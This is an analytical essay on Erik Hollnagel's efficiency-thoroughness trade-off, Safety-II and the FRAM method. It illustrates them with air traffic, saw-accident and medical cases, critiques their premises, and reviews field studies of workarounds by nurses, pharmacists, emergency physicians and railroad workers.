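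In the book, Hollnagel suggested insisting on thoroughness at critical transitions, where one group's work passes to another. In the Danish case, that could mean requiring the hospital to put every finding that needs action in the heading, so that the general practitioner could go on reading only headings. Hollnagel did not conclude that everyone should check everything, which would ruin productivity and might not even improve safety.

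### Eleven minutes an hour

Hollnagel's clearest example of how efficiency saves time comes from controllers guiding aircraft toward Frankfurt airport. In standard phraseology, a controller might tell a Lufthansa crew: "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved." This takes about 4.7 seconds. Controllers also use a shorter version, "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed," which takes about 3.0 seconds even with the local greeting "Gude."

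At peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive every hour, and controllers make about 14 transmissions to each, or 700 an hour. Saving one second on each transmission would free more than 11 minutes of every hour, and saving the full 1.7 seconds would free almost 20.

If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, the controllers would be talking for nearly 55 minutes of each hour, leaving about five minutes for pilots to read back 700 messages. At 3.0 seconds each, they would talk for 35 minutes. Real transmissions vary in length, so these figures are rough, but controllers who always used the full wording probably could not handle peak traffic on a single frequency. An airport that schedules 50 arrivals an hour may therefore rely on controllers to shorten their messages.

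Hollnagel's calculation covers only the benefit. The short version leaves out "identified", which means the controller has found the aircraft on radar, and "cleared", which means the crew has permission to fly the route. A Lufthansa crew that lands at Frankfurt every week will understand the short version, but a crew on its first visit may not. The readback is supposed to reveal any misunderstanding, but controllers listen to readbacks with only part of their attention, for equally good reasons. To judge whether the 11 minutes are worth having, somebody would also have to count how often crews misunderstand each version and how often controllers notice.

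### The saw operator

The book opens with an accident from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. A worker was splitting a board on a circular saw. His employer had provided a push stick to keep operators' hands away from the blade, and had told them to use it. The worker pushed the board with his fingers instead and lost his thumb. He told investigators that he had always worked this way without getting hurt, about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times in all.

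Hollnagel breaks the job into seven steps, from picking up the board to removing it from the table. Three of them are picking up the push stick, placing it on the board and putting it away. Without the stick, the operator had four steps, and every uneventful cut made the other three look more like wasted effort.

Manuele (2011), a safety specialist who reexamined Heinrich's work, notes that only the books survive, so researchers cannot examine how Heinrich gathered or analyzed his information. But the story is believable. In a 1989 case in OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, a US government record, a carpenter was using his thumbs to push small pieces of plywood through an unguarded table saw. The wood jammed and then slipped, and he lost the tip of his left thumb.

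A push stick does not make a saw safe, either. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission surveyed people injured by stationary saws in 2007 and 2008. About 36% of those who were pushing wood when they were hurt were using a push stick. As with the statistics on human error, this percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of uninjured operators use one.

### "Never wrong in itself"

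Hollnagel writes that making an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is "never wrong in itself", since people who are short of time and information cannot avoid it. Nobody looks into a trade-off that works, but when one fails badly, investigators look for a cause and find that somebody should have been more thorough. Hollnagel complains that people are therefore expected to be thorough whenever efficiency turns out to have been the wrong choice. Nobody can follow that rule, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, likewise calls human error a judgment made in hindsight about actions that made sense to workers at the time.

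This is a good argument against condemning people for making trade-offs at all, but it does not show that every trade-off is reasonable. Hollnagel's own principle implies that some are not. If an activity needs a minimum of thoroughness to succeed, a person who falls below that minimum has made a bad choice whether or not anything goes wrong. In 2019 Hollnagel wrote about the consequences of "making the wrong trade-off". Industry bodies that accept much of this approach also do not excuse every shortcut. Norsk Industri, a Norwegian employers' federation, advises companies to expect a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done and to ask workers what makes the rules hard to follow, but adds that the gap "does not legitimize non-compliance".

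A fairer way to judge the trade-off is to consider what the person knew when making it, what they could easily have found out, how much they stood to gain and how bad the possible harm was. The saw operator's choice looks poor by this standard. He knew what the blade could do, and the push stick was there to use. Suppose the stick took five seconds per cut. Skipping it 1,500 times would have saved about two hours in three months. Even if the risk per cut was only one in 100,000, far too small to detect from 1,500 uneventful cuts, operators would save about three and a half working weeks for every accident. Few people would accept losing a thumb to save that much time. The board may have jammed or slipped that day in a way it never had before, but boards sometimes do that, which is why push sticks exist.

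The trade was just as bad the 1,500 times he didn't lose his thumb, so a supervisor could have objected on the first day without hindsight. That doesn't settle whether he deserves the blame. If a foreman watched him do it 20 times a day and said nothing until the accident, Hollnagel's complaint fits the foreman's reaction very well.

A cancer case from the book, which Patient Safety Solutions also recounts, is harder to judge. An oncologist who saw 35 other patients the same day diagnosed a farmer with stomach cancer and scheduled chemotherapy before the final pathology report arrived. Both men were in a hurry because the farmer wanted to be ready for the haymaking season and the oncologist was about to leave for a two-week conference. The report apparently came back before treatment began, but nobody noticed that the pathologist had found lymphoma, which needs different treatment. That finding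 was in small type on the second page, while the oncologist's original diagnosis was in large type on the first. The farmer received the wrong chemotherapy and died five months later.

These decisions can be judged without knowing that the patient died. Scheduling the treatment early was defensible because the clinic could still have canceled it. But the oncologist should have read the final report before starting, since reading it would have taken a few minutes and the oncologist knew that a report was due and could change the treatment. The pathologist could have telephoned about the discrepancy. The layout of the form and the number of appointments made both omissions more likely, and the people responsible for the form and the schedule could also have foreseen the danger.

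The test is harder to apply once a trade-off has become a habit. Hollnagel notes that people make small trade-offs so often that they stop noticing them, and that habits that usually work can combine to produce an outcome nobody expected. The saw operator probably did not weigh anything up before his last cut. In such cases it makes more sense to judge how the habit began and whether anybody ever reviewed it. The Danish general practitioner could not have known from his own results that he was missing findings, but he could have asked the hospital what the headings covered, and the hospital's managers were in an even better position to tell him.

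The argument from hindsight also applies to good outcomes. Organizations that don't treat an accident as proof that a shortcut was foolish cannot consistently treat an uneventful day as proof that it was wise. They can still study how work goes right without assuming that whatever preceded a good result was good practice.

### Thoroughness in the past

Hollnagel states as a rule that efficiency in the present requires thoroughness in the past, and efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present. The Frankfurt controllers can say "OSMAX 25 Transition" because somebody has already designed that arrival route, published it on charts and loaded it into the aircraft's navigation systems. Without that preparation, they would have to read out the turns one at a time. The published route probably saves far more radio time than leaving out "cleared" does.

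Efficient workers can therefore be relying on work that other people did earlier. Hollnagel describes a ground crew pushing an aircraft back from its gate. Airlines have different pushback procedures, and each is supposed to give its own to the handling company, which then trains its staff. Ground crews serve many airlines, so they commonly use one general procedure for all of them. This time, the pilots were waiting for the ground crew to tell them to release the parking brake. The tug driver got a thumbs-up, took it as the signal to start and applied power. When the aircraft resisted, he applied more, and the nose landing gear collapsed. A general procedure is a sensible way to save time if somebody has first compared the airlines' procedures and found the differences that matter.

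Investigators make the same trade-off. They have to stop asking why at some point, since each further question takes time and money. If they stop at the tug driver, they finish sooner, but the next crew may still not know who is supposed to speak first. Hollnagel therefore regards a quick search for causes as trading thoroughness for efficiency, which will cause the organization problems later.

Patient Safety Solutions called the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application" and thought it would be most useful for designing new processes, when planners can still predict where people will take shortcuts. Hounsgaard later reported using the 17 rules this way for six years, to find the points in a workflow where staff must be thorough and give them time for it.

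## 2012 to 2015: Safety-II and its case for variable performance

If people make the same kinds of trade-off on good days and bad ones, managers who study only the bad days will not learn how work normally succeeds. Between 2012 and 2015 Hollnagel turned this idea into a program for managing safety. He published a book on a method for tracing how everyday variations in performance combine (2012), the white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* for EUROCONTROL (2013) and the book *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) then rewrote the white paper for health care under the same title.

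### Two definitions of safety

In *Right Flight*, a review of the 2014 book, Darby (2014) quotes Hollnagel's definitions. Safety-I is the condition in which accidents, incidents and near misses are as few as possible. Safety-II is the condition in which successful outcomes are as many as possible. Hollnagel also defines Safety-II as "the ability to succeed under varying conditions".

When the amount of work is fixed, the two definitions of safety agree on counts of outcomes. If an airport handles 1,000 landings and each is either a success or an accident, having the fewest accidents means having the most successes. The counts can diverge when the amount of work changes. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients and harms 500 of them, then treats 12,000 the next year and harms 720, successes rise from 9,500 to 11,280, but each patient's risk of harm also rises, from 5% to 6%. Hollnagel, Wears and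 Braithwaite write that more acceptable outcomes mean a higher level of safety, which would make the second year safer. They would probably reject that result, since they also say a system is unsafe if adverse outcomes occur. Using rates would avoid the problem, but a success rate is 100% minus the failure rate, so the two definitions would agree again.

The word "ability" in Hollnagel's definition makes Safety-II distinctive. A ward may harm nobody during an easy winter and still be unable to cope with a hard one.

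Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite also suggest that their definition resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity. It does so only by relabeling completed work as safety. A nurse still has to choose between waiting for a colleague to check a drug and moving on to the next patient.

Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for a set of beliefs as well as a definition. In his history, engineers first looked for faults in machinery, then in operators after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and later in organizations. He argues that each time they assumed they could take the system apart, find the failed part and fix it, and that they saw people as a hazard because people vary more than machines do. Leveson later called this description a straw man.

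### The argument, premise by premise

The case for Safety-II begins with the claim that nobody can fully specify the conditions of work. Hollnagel calls a system intractable if people only partly know how it functions, if describing it takes many details, and if it changes before anyone can finish the description. Almost by definition, nobody can write complete instructions for such a system. Which workplaces fit this description is an empirical question, and the white papers are not entirely consistent about it. EUROCONTROL described air traffic management as intractable, but two years later Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite listed aviation among the tractable, well-engineered systems where people need to adjust only a little. The two papers may be referring to different parts of aviation. The premise is truer of an emergency department than of a production line.

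People have to adjust because instructions are incomplete, and their adjustments are approximate because they are short of time and information. Hollnagel and his coauthors claim that these adjustments are the reason things go right. EUROCONTROL attributed the airlines' 2012 record of 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one in 500,000, to pilots, controllers, engineers and others adjusting their work to the conditions. But reliable engines and standard procedures could also produce a good record. To separate the effect of the adjustments from that of engines and procedures, somebody would have to estimate how many of those flights would have ended badly if everyone had stuck to the plan.

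The next premise is that success and failure happen in the same way. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, calls the opposite view the "hypothesis of different causes" and argues that the usual response to accidents depends on it. If accidents and ordinary days had the same causes, removing the causes of accidents would change ordinary days too.

The premise is right in that people adjust before both good and bad outcomes. The Frankfurt controllers shorten their messages on days when every crew understands them and on days when one does not. Something else must differ between those days, and Hollnagel argues that the adjustments combined differently. Investigators can therefore look for that difference even if nobody made an error.

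However, the premise does not make all ways of working equally safe. Drunk and sober drivers both steer and brake, and both usually get home, but drunk drivers crash far more often. The authors also limit the premise themselves, accepting that failures and malfunctions explain some accidents and that managers can treat most adverse events as simple without serious consequences. They say the number of cases that do not fit is growing, but do not estimate it.

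Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite then argue that constraining variability to prevent failures is counterproductive because it also affects successes. They give the example of a headache or asthma guideline of fifty or more pages. A doctor who had to read and apply all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems also have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who consulted them continuously would bring the system to a halt.

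These examples show that total constraint would stop the work, which few managers would dispute, but not that a particular constraint does more harm than good. The saw operator's push stick restricted how he could hold the board, but he could still have made the same cuts with it. Variability also has several sources, and some constraints reduce the harmful kind without reducing the useful kind. Limiting shift length, for example, reduces variability from tiredness and probably leaves nurses better able to adapt.

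Some of these claims are definitions, so no field study could refute them. They include the definition of safety as an ability and the statement in EUROCONTROL's glossary that human performance is variable but "never failing completely". A nurse who gives the wrong drug has failed at that task by any ordinary standard, though not in the way a burnt-out pump fails. Other claims can be tested against evidence. They concern how much of a workplace's success depends on adjustments, how many accidents happen without a failed part, and what a given rule prevents and what drawbacks it has.

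Hollnagel's conclusion that managers should study and support what goes right doesn't require premises as strong as his. If people adjust their work in ways their managers don't know about, a new rule may disrupt an adjustment that was preventing accidents. Managers therefore have good reason to observe ordinary work before changing it, even if many accidents have distinctive causes and many constraints are worthwhile.

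### The 9,999 uneventful cases

Both white papers illustrate the neglect of ordinary work with a diagram in which one event in 10,000 goes wrong and 9,999 go right. Regulators require reports on the failure, investigators look for its causes and researchers write books about it, but almost nobody studies the events that go right.

The figure is only an illustration. EUROCONTROL put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at about one in seven million. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite say that in hospitals things go wrong for a few percent to 10% of patients, or up to 1,000 in 10,000. They say the principle is the same because most cases still go right. But a hospital with 1,000 failures can learn much more from its failures than an airline with none, so the case for studying successes is stronger in aviation.

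The diagram does support collecting data on uneventful work, which the statistics on human error lack. But studying only successes would be as misleading as studying only failures. Suppose eight of 20,000 jobs fail when people take a certain shortcut, and two of 80,000 fail when they don't. The shortcut makes failure 16 times as likely. Observers who looked only at the jobs that went well would see the shortcut work every time, and even a complete record of the jobs done with it would show a 99.96% success rate.

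The diagram also does not show why the 9,999 cases went right. In some, a skilled adjustment may have prevented an accident. In others, the worker may have adjusted badly and been lucky, or nothing unusual may have happened.

The authors recommend choosing events to study by how often they happen rather than how severe they are. They argue that frequent small events are easier to understand and change, and may cost more in total than a rare large one. This is sensible advice for reducing delays and minor injuries, but it helps to prevent disasters only if they develop from the same everyday practices. EUROCONTROL wrote that whatever goes wrong has probably gone right many times before, "with the exception of major disasters". That exception may be unnecessary, since shuttles had flown safely with damaged O-rings before *Challenger* and ferries had sailed with open doors before Zeebrugge.

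### How FRAM works

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variability in linked functions can combine into an unexpected outcome. He introduced it in 2004 for investigating accidents and assessing safety, and analysts now also use it to design work. They first list the functions, which are the things that people, organizations or machines have to do, such as "to triage a patient". They then consider how the result of each function might vary, how those variations could affect other functions, and what to do about them.

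Each function appears in the model as a hexagon, with a corner for each of six aspects. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, applied the method to a draft guideline for an Australian intensive care unit that often had to cancel planned surgery at short notice because it had run out of beds. One function in the guideline was "plan actions for next day":

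| Aspect | Meaning | In this function |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | The staff meet |
| Output | The result | Actions for the next day, including whether the first heart operation can start at 7:00 |
| Precondition | What must be in place first | Bed plan, discharge plan, authorization to transfer overflow patients, number of nurses available |
| Resource | The people or materials needed | Nurse unit manager, consultants, nursing director, surgical representative |
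| Control | What guides or limits the function | Capacity for emergency admissions, number of planned operations, priorities among cases |
| Time | Time constraints | Meeting at 16:00, results due at 7:00 and 8:00 |

Couplings link functions, with the output of one serving as an aspect of another. For instance, the bed plan comes out of a separate meeting and is a precondition for this one. If it arrives late, the staff have to wait or guess. Couplings change with circumstances, so analysts draw a separate version of the model, called an instantiation, for each situation they want to examine.

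Tracing the couplings can reveal problems before a guideline comes into use. The Australian draft had 22 functions, but none was for telling the surgeons when the unit had spare beds. Many of the steps to take when the unit was full produced outputs that no other function used. Clay-Williams and colleagues also studied a Danish guideline for moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward. Several of its nine functions depended on a short-notice meeting of a doctor and a nurse from each department. When the clinicians saw this, they judged the meeting unrealistic and looked for another solution.

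The researchers credited the clinicians' discussions with most of the improvement and described FRAM as a tool for starting those discussions. They did not measure whether patients fared better under the revised guidelines, or test whether the same clinicians would have found the problems by discussing an ordinary flowchart.

### How acceptable variations combine

ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, describes an output by its timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and its precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). ICAO's example is making coffee. If somebody puts the filter in slightly crooked, the filter and the coffee powder may fall when somebody pours the water. Usually the person pouring checks the filter and straightens it, so in FRAM terms the second function (pouring the water) dampens the variability of the first (placing the filter).

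Variations can also add up. If three people each run 10 minutes late on a job with 20 minutes of slack, any two of the delays are harmless, but all three make the job late. Hollnagel's "resonance" goes beyond this kind of addition, because one person's variation can change how the next person works, as when a porter's late arrival leads a nurse to hurry and skip a check. The delay has then caused imprecision, and the two together may do more damage than either would alone. Hollnagel defines functional resonance as the noticeable variability that emerges when everyday variations too small to notice interact in unintended ways. He thinks analysts can anticipate some of these interactions because people respond to one another in fairly regular ways.

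He calls the resulting outcomes "non-causal", meaning that an investigator who works back through the events may never find a part that failed or a person who did something unusual. The term is confusing, because in ordinary language the porter's delay helped cause the missed check.

### A landing at Stuttgart

Macchi (2010) works through a numerical example in *A Resilience Engineering approach for the evaluation of performance variability*, a doctoral thesis that Hollnagel supervised. In 2008 Germany's air traffic control company was preparing to introduce a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The company's own safety assessment dealt mostly with technical failures and human errors. The assessors considered that controllers might come to rely on the warnings and pay less attention to altitude. They dismissed this hazard because controllers were not supposed to work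 that way, and so used work-as-imagined as evidence of what controllers would do.

Macchi modeled a controller guiding two aircraft toward Stuttgart airport. Interviews and observations at a control center had shown that controllers often send aircraft by a more direct route than the standard approach, which reduces their workload and gets the aircraft there sooner. Macchi then assumed two variations: somebody had enabled the transmission of low-altitude warnings imprecisely, and the controller cleared the first aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet earlier than expected. In this scenario, the system calculated a warning for that aircraft, but the warning did not appear on the controller's screen.

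To estimate the effect on how well the controller monitored the aircraft, Macchi gave a score to everything the monitoring depended on. A positive score meant that an output helped the next function to absorb variability, and a negative score meant that it forced the next function to vary more:

| | Too early | On time | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Acceptable | +1 | +2 | −1 |
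| Imprecise | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Monitoring had 13 incoming aspects, including radar data, training and working conditions. The early flight data scored +1 and the missing warning −2. Macchi assumed that the other 11 were acceptable and on time, so they scored +2 each. The rule was to score the function's output at the median, which was +2. That score could mean either precise but early or acceptable and on time, and Macchi chose the second.

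Macchi concluded that the combination of small variations had created a risk, because the monitoring was now acceptable rather than precise, and that the other functions had partly compensated for the missing warning. The calculation supports neither conclusion. If the warning had appeared and the clearance had come on time, all 13 scores would have been +2 and the median would have been the same. It would still have been the same if six of those scores had been −3. The median also gives the missing warning no more weight than the controller's working conditions, although the warning was there specifically to reveal that an aircraft was too low.

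Macchi acknowledged that the scores oversimplified reality and that the method set no acceptable level for combined variability. The model is more useful without the arithmetic. It shows that the controller's monitoring depends on someone else enabling the warnings properly, so an assessor should ask whether the controller would know if they were off. Macchi recommended using FRAM alongside conventional reliability analysis because FRAM does not cover technical failures.

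### Monitoring, dampening and amplifying

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite want managers to monitor how variability develops, dampen it where it may lead to harm, and amplify it where it may lead to something good.

Monitoring begins with asking people about their ordinary work. Darby reports that Hollnagel, in the 2014 book, suggests asking what they do when information is missing or when they cannot reach somebody, and how often they change the way they work. He expects people to answer less defensively than they would after an accident. The white papers add that managers have to give staff time to reflect on their work and share what they have learned, or the pressure to be efficient will leave no time for it.

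Dampening can mean reducing a variation or stopping it from spreading. For instance, putting every important finding in the heading of the Danish scan reports would dampen the effect of a doctor's reading only the headings. This is close to what a conventional safety manager would do, and it constrains how somebody works. It therefore fits badly with the white papers' statement that managers cannot manage safety by imposing constraints on normal work. Elsewhere the authors say, more plausibly, that managers should do more than "just" constrain variability.

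A manager could amplify a variation by teaching it to other people or providing the time and equipment it needs. If the direct routes into Stuttgart save time and keep aircraft safely apart, all the controllers could learn when to use them.

The hard part is deciding which variations to encourage. Hollnagel's guide describes managing variability, the last of FRAM's four steps, as beyond the basics it covers, and the white papers offer no test for telling useful variations from harmful ones. Often the same variation is both, as when an early clearance to descend is efficient on most days but dangerous when the warnings are off. A manager who knows this could keep the early clearances and make sure controllers can see whether the warnings are working, but somebody has to notice the connection first.

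The authors also argue that spending on safety is an investment in productivity. Under Safety-I, they say, managers see this spending as wasted if no accident follows, because nobody can prove that it prevented one. A Safety-II investment, they say, improves everyday work even if no accident would have happened without it. This could be an advantage, since managers can check whether everyday work has improved. But the authors also consider the investment justified if accidents do happen, so by their reasoning no outcome could show that the money was badly spent.

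### Noticing drift

The white papers describe the Safety-I response to drift as enforcing compliance and eliminating variability. Their own advice is to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure". They acknowledge, as a critic of Safety-II might, that many adverse outcomes stem from shortcuts that people take when they can and that accumulate while supervision or hazard identification is inadequate. They advise managers to keep an overall view of the work, look for small problems that may compound, intervene early with small adjustments and guard against optimism and confirmation bias.

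EUROCONTROL also recognized the pressure that produces drift. It cited the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organizations run every system at full capacity and use any improvement to work harder or faster. European air traffic managers had a target of tripling capacity and halving costs while making flying ten times safer, and EUROCONTROL warned that pursuing such targets separately would have unintended consequences.

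Regular study of ordinary work could reveal drift that accident statistics would miss. A manager who visited the warehouse every year would see the team stacking pallets four high, then five, then six. A manager who first visited in the third year would learn only that six was normal, and might praise the team's skill in handling such tall stacks. To recognize drift, the manager needs a record of earlier practice, which successive FRAM models could provide if analysts kept the old versions. To judge whether six is too many, someone also has to find out how much weight the bottom pallet can bear, which they can't learn by watching successful stacking.

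### Complement or replacement

Hollnagel and his coauthors describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary in both white papers, and Hollnagel does so again in his 2014 book. They say managers can keep many of their existing methods, perhaps with a different emphasis, because most adverse events are simple enough for those methods to handle. They want organizations to study everyday work as well.

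Other passages sound more like a call for replacement. The authors describe safety management based on the old assumptions as inappropriate for the 2010s and say the field may need something like a paradigm shift. The closing advice also became stronger between the two versions. In 2013 the authors wanted organizations to stop *limiting* their investigations to incidents. In 2015 Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite wanted them to study what goes right "instead of conducting investigations after the event", although they asked for only "some resources" for this.

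In practice, a hospital can use both approaches, investigating an operation on the wrong leg and also observing ten ordinary operations. The approaches are harder to combine as theories, because success and failure have different causes in Hollnagel's Safety-I but not in his Safety-II. The white papers deal with this by leaving simple events to Safety-I and the rest to Safety-II, but managers then have to tell which events are simple. A missed drug check may be one nurse's slip or a habit across the ward, and the hospital would have to study ordinary shifts to find out.

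## 2013 to 2026: What field studies show about adjustments and safety

Ordinary work is slow to study because researchers have to spend weeks watching people or persuade them to talk about breaking rules. They have done so on hospital wards, in pharmacies and doctors' offices, and along railroad tracks. Most recorded what people adjusted and why, but few recorded what happened to safety.

*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, half of them from the United States. Nurses worked around obstacles because of poorly designed processes, the needs of particular patients, the habits of their ward and the wish to look competent. Few of the studies measured the effects of workarounds. Fewer than a third defined the term, so one team may have called something a workaround that another would call ordinary problem-solving. The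 review selected studies because they described workarounds, so it can show that nurses use many kinds but not how often.

### What people adjust and why

For *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (2018), Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft interviewed 24 pharmacists and other staff at community pharmacies in north-west England and north Wales about times when they had deliberately broken procedure. Of the 31 examples they collected, they classed 14 as routine shortcuts, eight as responses to a situation such as short staffing, five as exceptional and four as attempts to get around a rule that seemed too restrictive.

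Some of these violations served patients. Pharmacists lent people medicine while they waited for a repeat prescription, and in one example a patient who urgently needed end-of-life care was given controlled drugs past their expiry date. Others mainly saved time. A dispenser skipped the questions that staff should ask before selling certain medicines because other customers were waiting. At one busy pharmacy, staff sometimes sent medicines out before the pharmacist had checked that they suited the patient. The pharmacist checked the prescriptions together at the end of the day, when patients might already have taken the medicine.

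Jones and colleagues point out that Safety-II usually presents adjustments as a way of keeping people safe, whereas many of the adjustments described in their interviews kept the line moving. The interviews fit Hollnagel's earlier account of trading thoroughness for efficiency rather better than they fit Safety-II.

They also conclude that most of the violations went right, but their method could not establish this. Before each interview, the researchers warned participants that they would tell a line manager about any patient harm not already disclosed at work, and nobody then disclosed any. One pharmacist, though, described handing over the wrong strength of metformin, a diabetes drug, after rushing the final check while patients reached over to pick things up. The same pharmacist said an area manager had once discouraged reporting an error with a controlled drug, because the patient was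 unharmed and the report would take a lot of paperwork. An organization that adjusts its reporting in this way loses the evidence it needs to judge its other adjustments.

After the metformin error, the pharmacist closed the shop, and a second pharmacist arrived two hours later. Closing was a small version of Woods's sacrifice judgment, and it worked, but the pharmacist remarked that they had needed to close the shop to get help. While staff had coped by cutting checks, their managers had seen a pharmacy that was open and serving customers.

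Familiarity with patients can also lead people to drop a check. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey in which 199 nurses at two US children's hospitals rated how far they broke protocol when matching a drug to the patient's record, checking the patient's identity and documenting the dose. The nurses reported more violations in emergencies than in routine work, and more for identity checks than for the other two steps. Violations differed between units but not between the two hospitals. In routine work, nurses who treated cancer, blood disorder and transplant patients reported more identity-check violations than other nurses did. In emergencies, the units differed on all three steps.

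Children often stay on the cancer and transplant units for weeks or months, so the researchers suggested that nurses who know a child see less need to check the child's identity. That is reasonable, but a nurse who recognizes the child can still be holding another child's medicine. The survey could not show how often this happened because it recorded only nurses' impressions, on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal", and not errors.

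Sometimes a tool that managers introduce to improve safety creates the pressure. At one of the Australian hospitals that Debono and colleagues observed, the computer showed an alert beside the name of every patient whose medicine was overdue, and anyone could look up which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described the alert as a sign that they had failed. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's record, and nurses regarded it as a reminder. They also shared responsibility for patients as a team, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers recorded a workaround in which nurses marked an overdue medicine as "delayed", which removed the alert without getting the medicine to the patient any sooner.

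Following every rule also had drawbacks for staff. Nurses said that colleagues on one ward, who avoided workarounds, often worked through their breaks and stayed late.

Whole workplaces also make different trade-offs. *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant, Checkland and colleagues, 2017) is a study of how eight British general practices (family doctors' offices) handled test results. One researcher watched staff for 1,787 hours, and the team did 62 interviews. Staff at all eight described the formal routine similarly, but five practices had no written protocol, and staff at the other three rarely looked at theirs.

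Most practices sent each result to the doctor who had ordered the test, who knew the patient but might be away for several days. One practice where all the partners worked part-time shared the results among whoever was on duty, because staff thought delay was dangerous. Another paired each doctor with a "buddy" who handled the other's results during absences and gradually got to know the other's patients. Each arrangement reduced one risk and increased another. Grant and colleagues regard these arrangements as legitimate ways of achieving safety but did not compare how many important results each practice missed or handled late.

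### Scans that busy doctors do not order

An emergency physician who falls behind can save time by ordering fewer scans. Martini, Monas and Hodgson (2026), in *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*, looked for this in 287,925 visits to an academic hospital between 2019 and 2024. An automated system assigned patients to the 77 physicians in rotation, so physicians could not pick easy cases when they were tired. The researchers numbered each physician's patients from the first to the 17th of the day, and adjusted for age, sex, urgency, main complaint and time of arrival.

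| Imaging | First patient | 17th patient |
|---|---|---|
| CT with contrast | 21.8% | 19.6% |
| Any CT | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Plain X-ray | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Ultrasound | 9.9% | 9.2% |

Orders for CT without contrast did not change. These scans are quick, and doctors commonly use them to look for a stroke or a head injury. A contrast scan takes longer because staff have to place an IV line, check the patient's kidney function and inject the contrast agent. Martini and colleagues infer that physicians postponed slow, less urgent scans but kept those for diagnoses they could not risk missing.

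The figures support this only in part. The researchers predicted that plain X-rays would hardly change, since they are also quick, but X-rays fell by more percentage points than ultrasound did. Contrast scans are not always optional either, because doctors use them to look for blood clots in the lungs and tears in the aorta, which can kill within hours. The type of scan does not show whether a particular patient needed it.

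Martini and colleagues did not measure missed diagnoses, return visits or deaths, and they acknowledge that the reduction could be either safe or dangerous. Elsewhere they write that imaging fell "without evidence of harm", but they collected no evidence about harm. Contrast scans fell by one for about every 45 patients seen 17th instead of first. If one in 20 of those missing scans would have changed the patient's treatment, about one in 900 patients seen 17th would be affected. No physician could notice that from experience, but the hospital might if it linked its imaging records to later diagnoses.

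Workload may not be the whole cause, either. The 17th patient usually arrives near the end of a shift, when ordering a slow scan means leaving the result to a colleague. The study could not separate the effect of the shift ending from the effect of being busy.

Most earlier research found the opposite pattern, with physicians ordering more imaging when the department was crowded. The usual explanation is that a scan replaces time spent questioning and examining the patient. *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2025) describes how crowding could lead to more testing. The researchers recorded about 24 hours of video from cameras worn by 11 emergency physicians, then asked them about selected clips. At busy times, physicians tended to take what they called a "shotgun" approach, ordering many tests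 at once for less urgent patients so that the results would be ready sooner.

A physician can therefore save time by ordering fewer tests or by ordering more of them early. Hollnagel's principle is compatible with both, so it usefully describes what busy physicians are doing but is a poor guide to what they will do next. Testing it requires predicting which part of the work physicians will cut. Martini and colleagues made such a prediction, which was right about contrast scans and wrong about X-rays.

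### Counting errors as well as workarounds

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring safety, in Dutch hospitals. Observers watched nurses give medicines 5,793 times to 1,230 patients. The nurses were supposed to scan barcodes on the medicine and on the patient's wristband, but they used a workaround in 66% of cases. The most common workaround was not scanning at all, followed by not scanning patients who had no wristband.

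After statistical adjustment, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If nurses made errors with 5% of the medicines they gave without a workaround, they would make errors with about 14% of those they gave with one.

These figures include workarounds that were not followed by an error, which accident statistics leave out. They are evidence against the idea that workarounds usually make ordinary work safer, at least for barcode scanning.

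It does not show how many errors the workarounds caused. In 78% of the errors, the patient did not receive a prescribed medicine. A nurse who doesn't scan may overlook a medicine on the list, but hurry may also cause a nurse both to skip the scan and to forget the medicine. Making that nurse scan would leave less time for other work. If a patient has no wristband to scan, the remedy is to supply one. The researchers later used the same observations, from four general hospitals, to look for the conditions that lead to workarounds. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, they argue that identifying workarounds is essential for designing software that fits the way nurses work.

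The study also measured errors, which are more common than injuries. A missed dose may matter if the drug is an antibiotic but rarely does if it is a vitamin.

Some adjustments add a safeguard instead of removing one. Waterson and colleagues describe a study of US railroads in which researchers visited five locations, rode with train crews and accompanied track inspectors. The workers listened to radio messages meant for others so they would know where the trains were. Dispatchers and train crews also warned track workers about trains arriving at unexpected times or from unexpected directions. No rule required these warnings, which the workers called "courtesies".

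In several cases, somebody overheard that a crew was on a track without permission, or that a dispatcher was about to send a train onto an occupied track, and called in to prevent a possible collision. These incidents support Hollnagel's case better than most of the hospital studies because it is clear what the adjustment prevented. The railroads were developing digital devices that could have sent each message only to its intended recipient. Without a substitute, such as a shared map of trains and workers, these devices would have removed a safeguard that was not in any rulebook.

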